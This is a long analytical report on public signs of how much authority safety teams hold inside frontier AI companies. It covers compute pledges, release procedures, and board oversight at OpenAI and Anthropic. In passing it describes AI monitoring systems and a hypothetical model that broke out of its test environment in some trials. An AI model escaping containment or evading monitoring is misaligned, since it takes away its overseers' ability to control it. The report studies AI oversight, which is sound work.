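# Public indicators of safety team authority inside frontier AI companies

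## What authority a safety team can have and what outsiders can see of it

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They also employ people whose main task is to assess or reduce the dangers of the company's own models. These groups have names such as preparedness, alignment or safeguards, and "safety team" here refers to all of them. The companies still largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to use or sell, so much depends on whether management listens to these teams. Outsiders cannot see those internal discussions, so journalists, researchers and regulators look for visible signs of a team's standing, such as a delayed release or a team leader's resignation.

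Much of a safety team's work is measurement. In the first version of its safety rules, OpenAI (2023) assigned its Preparedness team to test models for dangerous abilities, watch for misuse, forecast new risks and report monthly to management and the board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers imitate a determined attacker, who would find ways around a model's refusals, by using a version that almost never refuses a request. Other safety staff build filters and monitoring systems, or study how to train models that behave as intended.

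Companies connect test results to decisions through a safety framework, a published set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI's 2025 framework is typical. It has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

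Anthropic still describes its framework as voluntary. But lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on such frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements.

### Where safety work meets a decision

OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it tests its models throughout training and deployment, so a safety team's findings can matter well before launch. At four points, those findings bear on a decision that someone in management might prefer to make differently.

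During training, the decision is whether to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The post also describes a much smaller decision of this type. When a monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

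The next step is internal use by employees, which often begins before public release. A model with access to a company's own code and networks can do damage there. Anthropic has a review for this step, which its *Risk Report* (2026) covers in a separate section.

Release is the decision outsiders know best. By then the team should have reported what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, and someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

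Withdrawal means taking back access that people already have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. Withdrawing a model from paying customers would be harder, since they may have built products on it.

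All four depend on a less visible decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold at all. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued in 2026 that its earlier policy had given it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. A team that decides whether a threshold has been crossed may therefore have more influence than its place in the release procedure suggests.

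### A ladder of authority

A team's power over these decisions can be at one of five levels, from weakest to strongest: information, consultation, recommendation, approval and veto.

The lowest level of authority is a right to receive information. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to give regular briefings to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management. The trust has other powers too, but briefings alone would only keep it informed.

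Consultation means that decision-makers ask for an opinion but can decide without it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews test results and recommends whether to release a model, may ask independent experts for their view of the evidence. It weighs their answer alongside the other information it considers.

SAG makes recommendations to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. This is roughly a right to have its recommendations heard, although OpenAI's leadership may also decide without SAG's participation.

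When approval is required, a step cannot go ahead until whoever holds that authority agrees. SAG's approval is required for threat models, the written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, but not for releases.

A veto is a right to block a decision, where management cannot override the block on its own. OpenAI's board of directors has a veto because it can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

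Approval and veto can be hard to tell apart. The difference is whether management can bypass whoever holds the power. If the chief executive may waive the approval, or replace the employee who gives it, a refusal can at most delay the decision. An approval that belongs to directors or trustees works much more like a veto. Anthropic, for instance, needs the consent of both its board and its trust for a risk report when the argument for proceeding relies partly on the model adding little risk to what already exists. The term "sign-off" can obscure the kind of authority involved, because people use it for required recommendations as well as required approvals.

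### Formal and real authority

The ladder describes rights. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. It uses information to explain how someone can have one without the other.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike at first, some of which would turn out very badly. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects would yield. If the boss finds out, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate finds out, she accepts his proposal. She keeps the right to overrule him but has no reason to use it, because a blind choice could be a disaster and his favourite is, on average, good for her too.

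If the boss informs herself with probability *E* and the subordinate informs himself with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. For example, if the boss informs herself in one case in four and the subordinate in four in five, he controls the outcome in 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of cases without any formal right to. If the boss becomes so busy that she informs herself in only one case in ten, his share rises to 72%, and in the model it rises further because a subordinate who expects to get his way works harder. Urgency has a similar effect because a boss with little time checks less. All this assumes that the two want broadly similar things. If their aims conflict too much, the boss no longer defers to the subordinate even when he is better informed.

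Two imaginary companies show what this means for a safety team. At the first, the team can only make recommendations. It finds that a new model broke out of its test environment in 3 of 40 trials, and asks for three more weeks before launch. The chief executive has a dozen other launches to think about and nobody else who can interpret the result. She also knows what the board would ask if something went wrong, so she delays the launch by three weeks.

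At the second company, the safety team has a written veto over every release of a high-risk model. The product division calls its launch a "limited preview", a term the rule does not mention, and gives the team the model four days beforehand. The head of the team could insist that a preview is a release, but he has no finished tests to support him, and his predecessor lost the job after a similar quarrel, so he allows the launch. The first company's team is stronger in practice, although an outsider comparing the two rulebooks would conclude the opposite.

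The second case also points to a limit in applying the theory. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate makes the proposal and an uninformed boss accepts it. In an AI company, the people who built the product usually propose the launch, and the safety team checks it. Haste may then strengthen the product side. Aghion and Tirole note that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they become involved only when it arrives. A safety team that first sees a model a few days before launch is in much the same position.

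In their remarks on reputation, they add that a boss who wants to keep subordinates motivated may leave small matters to them and overrule them only on important ones. So a safety team could win ten disputes over minor updates and still lose the one over the flagship model.

People also mistake good safety research and testing for authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), says the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. Only the last of these concerns authority. A team can publish excellent research without having any say over launches, or have the power to stop a model but only poor tests to base the decision on. OpenAI's tests missed the failures of July 2026, yet access to the model still ended.

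A safe model does not prove that the company's safety team is strong, since the model may lack dangerous abilities. The team's authority is probably hardest to distinguish from the company's own caution. A chief executive who holds back a model on her own initiative shows that she is careful, but only a disagreement with her safety team would show whether she gives way to it.

### Six signals and what makes them informative

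Since such disagreements mostly happen in private, outsiders rely on six kinds of indirect evidence.

- Release delays should show that a team can make management give up something it wants. A delay costs revenue and lets competitors catch up, so observers doubt that a company would accept one just for appearances.
- Reporting lines, meaning whom the head of the team answers to, should show how directly a warning reaches the people who decide. A safety head who reports to the chief executive does not need a product manager to pass on bad news.
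- Compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models, should show how management ranks safety work when every team wants the same chips. Observers look at it because it is scarce and because safety work can need a lot of it: OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors.
- Sign-off powers should show which decisions need the team's word. Companies publish many of these rules, so an outsider can compare them with what happens later.
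- Headcount should show whether a team has enough people to test each model and follow up what it finds. A team that cannot finish its tests in time has little to bring to the decision, which is one reason why people watch staff numbers.
- The seniority of departures should show what the best-informed people think of the team's influence. A senior researcher gives up pay and position by leaving, and may know of disputes that never became public.

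Most of this information reaches outsiders through the company. When OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026, it shared the news with one outlet first, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Job postings can also reveal reporting lines. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) used a posting to describe the duties of OpenAI's next head of preparedness and where the role sits in the company. Williams and Freund object that even Anthropic's regular risk reports rest largely on self-reporting, since the company judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

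A signal is evidence of a strong safety team to the extent that it would appear more often if the team were strong than if it were weak. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio. If the signal would appear equally often in both cases, an outsider learns nothing from it about the team's strength, however impressive it looks.

When a company doubles in size, its safety team is likely to double too, whether or not management listens to it. A written right of approval constrains management little until somebody uses it, so companies with weak teams can grant one too. Senior people leave strong teams as well as weak ones, sometimes for a better offer. The absence of a signal can also mislead. If management expects its safety team to object, it may allow time for the tests from the start, and the model then comes out on schedule with no visible trace of the team's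 influence.

Delays raise the same difficulty, because software also runs late when it has faults or when chips are short. OpenAI's training pause of August 2026 looks like stronger evidence of a safety team's authority than most delays, since the company gave safety as the reason and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), had never before paused parts of its development for that reason. But the pause came only weeks after a security incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Embarrassed managers might have ordered a pause after that even if the safety team had little influence, so the pause is weaker evidence of the team's authority than it would have been without the incident.

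## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power

A share of computing power should be easier to judge than a delay or a reporting line because it is a number. OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind on July 5, 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to make AI systems that are much smarter than people follow human intentions. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up that researcher's work, so the team could do little without chips.

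OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, not later purchases. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so the compute was pledged to the problem rather than to that team alone. It also described the effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. It did not say how it would schedule the compute over the four years, what unit it would measure it in, or whether "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received.

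People shortened the pledge almost immediately. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post omitted "to date" and wrote of a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured "over the next four years", which readers could easily take to mean a share of everything the company would acquire by 2027.

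### Accounts of what the team received

Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Within days, Fortune published Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and between budget meetings researchers could apply for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. According to these sources, management routinely turned down the team's applications. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

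People close to the team were well placed to know what it had asked for and what it got. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, so readers cannot tell how many of them had a quarrel with management. They also disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was reinstated, and Sutskever never returned to work. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue successfully for its chips. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. The team's compute depended heavily on Sutskever's influence if the five are right, but if there was a shortage from the start, even a cofounder could not get management to honour the pledge.

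Kahn doesn't say how often other teams' requests were refused, which makes the safety team's record harder to interpret. Product teams may also have been refused often, and if their rate was similar, the refusals would not show that the safety team was unusually weak.

William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account under his own name in testimony to the US Senate that September. He told the senators that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

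In the summer of 2024, Senator Schatz's office published a letter in which a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was devoting. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, so the second question did not apply. It also described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety and said it had always meant the resources for efforts across the company. Altman repeated this in a post that NDTV reproduced, promising at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company".

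OpenAI was right that it had never promised all of the compute to the Superalignment team. But in 2023 it had tied the pledge to superintelligence alignment and listed work on current models separately. Once the purpose became "AI safety", OpenAI could also count content filters and tests of existing products, much of which it would have done anyway. Altman's post also no longer limited the pledge to compute secured by July 2023, a limit OpenAI had kept in its letter. The people who spoke to Kahn mostly knew one team's budget. Their accounts show that the team was short of compute, but testing the broader 2024 promise would require adding up what every safety group at OpenAI used, which only the company can do.

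A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a figure for the team's share of compute in April 2026. In the passage, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that better hardware went to profit-making work, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying that the commitment had never been realistic.

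Four people are a fair number for a team that had about 25 members at the end. But some of them may also have spoken to Kahn two years earlier, so the two reports may not be independent. Leike would have known his team's allocation well, but calculating a percentage also requires the company's total computing power, which fewer people would have known. The range looks like an estimate because its upper end is twice its lower end.

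Murati's reported remark is probably better evidence of the team's standing than the percentage. If the executive who helped decide on the team's requests thought the promise unrealistic, Leike would have gained little by appealing to it. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". A company that ignores its safety researchers needs such a tool at least as much as one that listens to them, so the announcement alone was poor evidence of the team's strength.

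### How much 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

In a company that grows quickly, these readings lead to very different amounts of compute. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute at the time of the pledge, where a unit is the work a fixed amount of hardware can do in a year, and that the total then triples every year. The rate is invented but plausible. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year.

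| Year | Company's compute | A fifth of the original stock, spread over four years | A fifth of the original stock, every year | A fifth of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.56%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.19%) | 20 (0.74%) | 540 (20%) |
| Total | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

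In the fourth year, a fifth of all compute is 540 units, 108 times the 5 units from an even spread of the original stock. OpenAI's 2023 wording fits either of the smaller readings, but many people who heard "20 percent" probably assumed the largest.

How far the New Yorker's figure falls short also depends on the reading. In the first year of the example, 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute is 1 or 2 units, well below the 5 units of an even spread and far below 20. But the four sources may have been thinking of the company's compute in spring 2024, when it might already have doubled to 200 units. Then 2 percent would be 4 units, only slightly less than an even spread.

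OpenAI could also literally keep its promise by providing most of the compute in the final year. If alignment research received 2 units a year for three years and the remaining 14 in the fourth, those 14 units would be only about 0.5 percent of that year's compute. The four years run until July 2027, so on this reading nobody can yet prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

However, compute delivered late would be less useful if dangerous models arrive first. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. When the extra safety compute comes from customers, Gan's baseline solution concentrates it early in the period. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, this allocation lowers it to 51 percent. These numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can test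 yet, but starting early matters because research can only reduce the danger of models that come after it.

Gan also considers whether a company should commit to a fixed share of compute before anyone knows how well the safety research will work. Among the rules Gan tested, committing early has little downside unless the research also makes models more capable. This weakens one possible defence of the vagueness in OpenAI's pledge, that nobody in 2023 could know how much compute the work would need.

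The pledge gave the team no formal authority over any chips, however the 20 percent is interpreted. Management reviewed the budget each quarter and could refuse a request without breaking a written rule. The team had to argue for its compute again at every review, and by most accounts management turned it down.

### The 20 percent that OpenAI spends on monitoring

The pledge is easy to confuse with OpenAI's estimate, published in an August 2026 post, that monitoring requires additional compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens during some kinds of training as well as in finished products. Detectors check every token, or small piece of text, that a model produces, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more compute.

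According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring system covers training and tests in which a model can use tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. It also covers use of the more capable Astra. The 20 percent is therefore a share of the compute that particular models use while running, which is much less than OpenAI's total compute. Suppose that in the fourth year of the example, 300 of the company's 2,700 units go to monitored inference. Monitoring then needs 60 units, or about 2 percent of the total.

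eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* turned the estimate into "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". That is not quite right even for a cluster that runs nothing but monitored models. For every 100 units of inference it would do 20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would take up a sixth of its capacity.

Monitoring uses compute to safeguard existing models, whereas the Superalignment team wanted it for experiments on how to align future ones. The amount monitoring uses depends on the number of runs, and no safety researcher can redirect it to other work. It is still some evidence of authority, because the researchers who build new models give up capacity they could have used, and somebody had to make them accept that.

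The same post contains a more direct sign that safety work had priority. OpenAI had paused many projects involving Astra until it could move them to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment work first. The Superalignment team reportedly never received such priority. However, the account of the Astra projects comes only from OpenAI, and no former employees have confirmed or disputed it.

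The broad wording OpenAI used in 2024 could let it count monitoring towards the pledge, and so keep the pledge without giving alignment researchers any computing power. In the example, one year of monitoring takes 60 units, three times the 20 units the pledge required over all four years on the smallest reading.

### What other companies have disclosed

Anthropic published its own figure for the share of compute used for safety in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

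Anthropic estimated how much compute its safety work used in a particular week, whereas OpenAI had only restated a promise in its reply to the senators. But Anthropic's figure is a share of its research and development compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. If research and development hypothetically took half of Anthropic's compute, safety work would have used 3 percent of the total. That week may also have been unusual, for instance if a large training run had just ended.

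Anthropic's 6 percent and OpenAI's 1 to 2 percent measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic's safety staff have several times the influence. Anthropic counted safety work across the company in 2026, as a share of research compute. The New Yorker's sources described one OpenAI team in 2023 and 2024, as a share of all compute. Neither figure shows how much compute the staff had asked for.

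The 6 percent figure is for now Anthropic's own estimate, but the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements from inside. Anthropic has also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

A securities filing would be a stronger place for a figure of this kind, since investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before it sold shares to the public, and refers on the cover to its commitment to AI safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) lists ten main points from the filing. One is that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. None gives a share of compute for safety, though the filing is long and could contain one that he left out.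 Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would be willing to pay for safety.

Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a comparable share, and Meta and xAI may not have either. The lack of a published figure is weak evidence about their safety teams. A company may keep even a generous safety budget secret so that rivals cannot work out its plans, and a company with a small one may also want to avoid embarrassment.

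### What a checkable figure would need

A company would give outsiders useful information if it published a statement like this: "From January to March, research on aligning future models used 4 percent of all the compute we owned or rented, counted in chip-hours and adjusted for the speed of each chip. The head of alignment decided how to use it. An outside auditor compared the figure with our records." No company is known to have published anything so complete.

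The hardest part is defining what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, and a company that wants to report a large number can count all of that work as safety research. Naming a narrower purpose, as OpenAI did in 2023, helps only if the company keeps to it.

The adjustment for speed matters because old chips do less work. If the team has 2 percent of a company's chips, and each does a third of the work of the newer chips elsewhere, the team has about 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity.

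The sentence about who allocates the compute may be the most important one for judging a team's authority. A team that controls only 2 percent of the company's compute for a whole year can plan long experiments and run them even if management dislikes them, whereas a team with 5 percent has a reason to avoid quarrels with management if management can take the compute back next quarter.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way for outsiders to check such statements. Each company would log every task run on its chips, including the chip-hours, chip type, user and kind of work. It would then weight the chips by type and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. With further auditing measures, they think the error could stay at about 6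 percent.

The system is designed to verify that companies have slowed down. In the example given, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, and an error of that size would hardly obscure the change. But the same error could hide a safety team's entire share if that share is 1 or 2 percent. An auditor assessing how a safety team is faring would learn more by also checking how many chip-hours the team requested and received, and how other teams' requests did in the same quarter.

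## Who may stop a release under the companies' written rules

A safety team that must argue for its chips every quarter could still be powerful if the company's rules let it hold back a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published rules for handling dangerous models, so outsiders can compare sign-off powers without relying on leaks.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's procedure is in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, and internal agents that go substantially beyond earlier systems. When it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision. Such a rule would help a safety team if a product division called its launch a "limited preview" and it was unclear whether the procedure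 applied.

Staff first run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached the High or Critical threshold. The SAG reads the report and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The SAG also considers how reliable the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine its conclusion.

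For a model that needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one to a safeguard, give evidence of how well it works, and assess the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

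The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to launch, and may accept risks that the SAG considered too high. OpenAI says the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning that it cannot stop a launch by withholding its recommendation, because management can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review management's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

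Management also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The chair could therefore decide the SAG's position even if most members disagreed. Management could decline to reappoint a member who objected too often, and outsiders would probably not notice because OpenAI does not name the members in the framework.

The SAG can make recommendations, which puts it in the middle of the ladder of authority, but it has more power over the earlier question of whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model is judged to have reached the Critical level, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

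OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive. Staff may therefore find out if the chief executive overrules the SAG. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model, but it does not explicitly promise to publish the SAG's recommendations, so outsiders cannot count how often management has rejected them.

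### Whether the 2025 version still applies

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, after finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already in progress. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), most of the framework dates from December 2023, and OpenAI said it no longer suited the systems it was building.

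OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by early December 2026. On September 1, it applied the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra* (2026) and designated Astra its first Critical model, which it released two days later. At the end of that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices. None of the posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page announces one. A longer post of November 18, *Managing frontier AI risk*, explains the company's controls from training to release but does not appear to replace the procedure for deciding on a launch.

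In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Instead, it described stricter safeguards in a series of posts during August and September and left the framework unchanged. The safeguards may well be good, but the management that wanted to resume work on Astra also decided what would count as adequate, and did so within weeks.

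Some of OpenAI's newer practices go further than the framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use, so employees cannot start using a model until it has passed. In its September post on training, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Both checks would come much earlier than a release decision, when less money and fewer promises to customers depend on the result. An outsider would still need to know who judges the result and who can waive the requirement. The overview doesn't include this information or name the person who approved Astra's release.

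### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's other rulebook is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It is the company's official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI considers a risk serious enough to cover if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework also sets risk tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, and takes a tentative approach to harmful manipulation.

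OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also has to document why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the SAG's recommendations. But it refers readers to the 2025 procedure for who approves a launch. The legal framework therefore gives the SAG no new power over releases. For European purposes, it adds oversight of these risks by the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited.

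The SAG, the heads of safety systems, preparedness and information security, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and other executives can propose changes to the framework. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI then presents material changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight" and publishes them with reasons within 30 days. This is weaker than requiring approval, because OpenAI's staff can change the rules without a vote by either body unless one of them intervenes.

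### The board committee that can halt a launch

The SSC has stronger powers than these procedures give it, because OpenAI made commitments about it to Delaware and California. OpenAI's operating business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan and agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose it.

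OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the nonprofit's board. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that it can require safeguards or halt a deployment. Under the signed terms in the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the operating company's directors and the SSC's members must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. A director of an ordinary company who wanted to postpone a profitable launch would have to expect objections based on shareholder value, which these terms rule out.

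According to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the operating company's directors. On paper, this lets it replace a board that ignores the SSC. But in October 2025 the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC and sits only on the nonprofit's board. The directors would therefore mostly have to dismiss themselves. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, pointed out that this overlap seriously weakens the nonprofit's power to hire and fire.

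To reduce the overlap, Delaware gave OpenAI one year to have at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the operating company's board. OpenAI must also tell the state's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Two separate directors would still be a small minority if the boards otherwise stay the same, though one of them chairs the SSC, which can stop a launch.

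The SSC is not publicly known to have stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay until certain safeguards were in place, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have imposed conditions that OpenAI met quietly, or accepted everything management proposed. Its power counts as a veto on the ladder, but outsiders can't judge how firmly the committee would apply it without a recorded use.

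After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, they addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SSC and the SAG because, they wrote, both held "oversight responsibility for safety". They also addressed it to a Mission Advisory Council, which has no role in either of OpenAI's frameworks. Dismissed employees have few other people to write to, so the letter is weak evidence that the SSC has much influence on launches. But it suggests that the published rules leave out part of OpenAI's safety oversight.

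### Anthropic's changes in 2026

The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigned two central judgements jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decided whether a model was still below the next danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. This gave the officer a right of approval, one level above the SAG's right to recommend. The joint role probably remains in the 2026 versions, which reorganised much of the rest of the policy.

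The value of that right depends on who holds it. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the role in October 2024. A chief executive would find it hard to dismiss or ignore a cofounder. But Kaplan was responsible for much of the research that produced the models, so his approval is not the same as approval from a separate safety team.

In early 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's best-known promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule, under which the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. The new rules allow more flexible responses. A board member wrote that Anthropic no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast", meaning to commit itself in advance to a course it could not change. An executive told TIME that making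 commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Under its earlier promise, Anthropic was supposed to stop training a model if it found that it could not make the model safe. It has replaced this automatic stop with Risk Reports. In each one, it must assess the overall risk and the marginal risk, meaning how much its own model adds to the danger that other companies' models already create. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic can therefore signal that it finds the whole industry's risk unacceptably high while still proceeding with its own model.

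Under a rule introduced in the same overhaul, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any report that relies partly on marginal risk, so the trust can veto such a report. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also has rules for outside review of the reports, including how Anthropic selects the reviewers and what access they get. The 2026 changes relaxed what Anthropic must do when a model is dangerous, but they made it harder for management, acting alone, to rely on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous.

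The trust also has power through the board. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to elect a majority of the directors within four years, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. That could matter more than any single approval, because a board majority can replace the chief executive. Under the original arrangement, however, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

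### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies described their decision-makers in less detail in their 2025 frameworks, which they may have since revised. Google DeepMind required a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the general release of a model that had reached one of the company's danger thresholds. An "appropriate corporate governance body" had to find the safety case adequate. The company gave several internal councils as examples of bodies that review its responses to dangerous capabilities. One is the AGI Safety Council, which cofounder Shane Legg has led. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind extended the safety case requirement to some large-scale internal uses.

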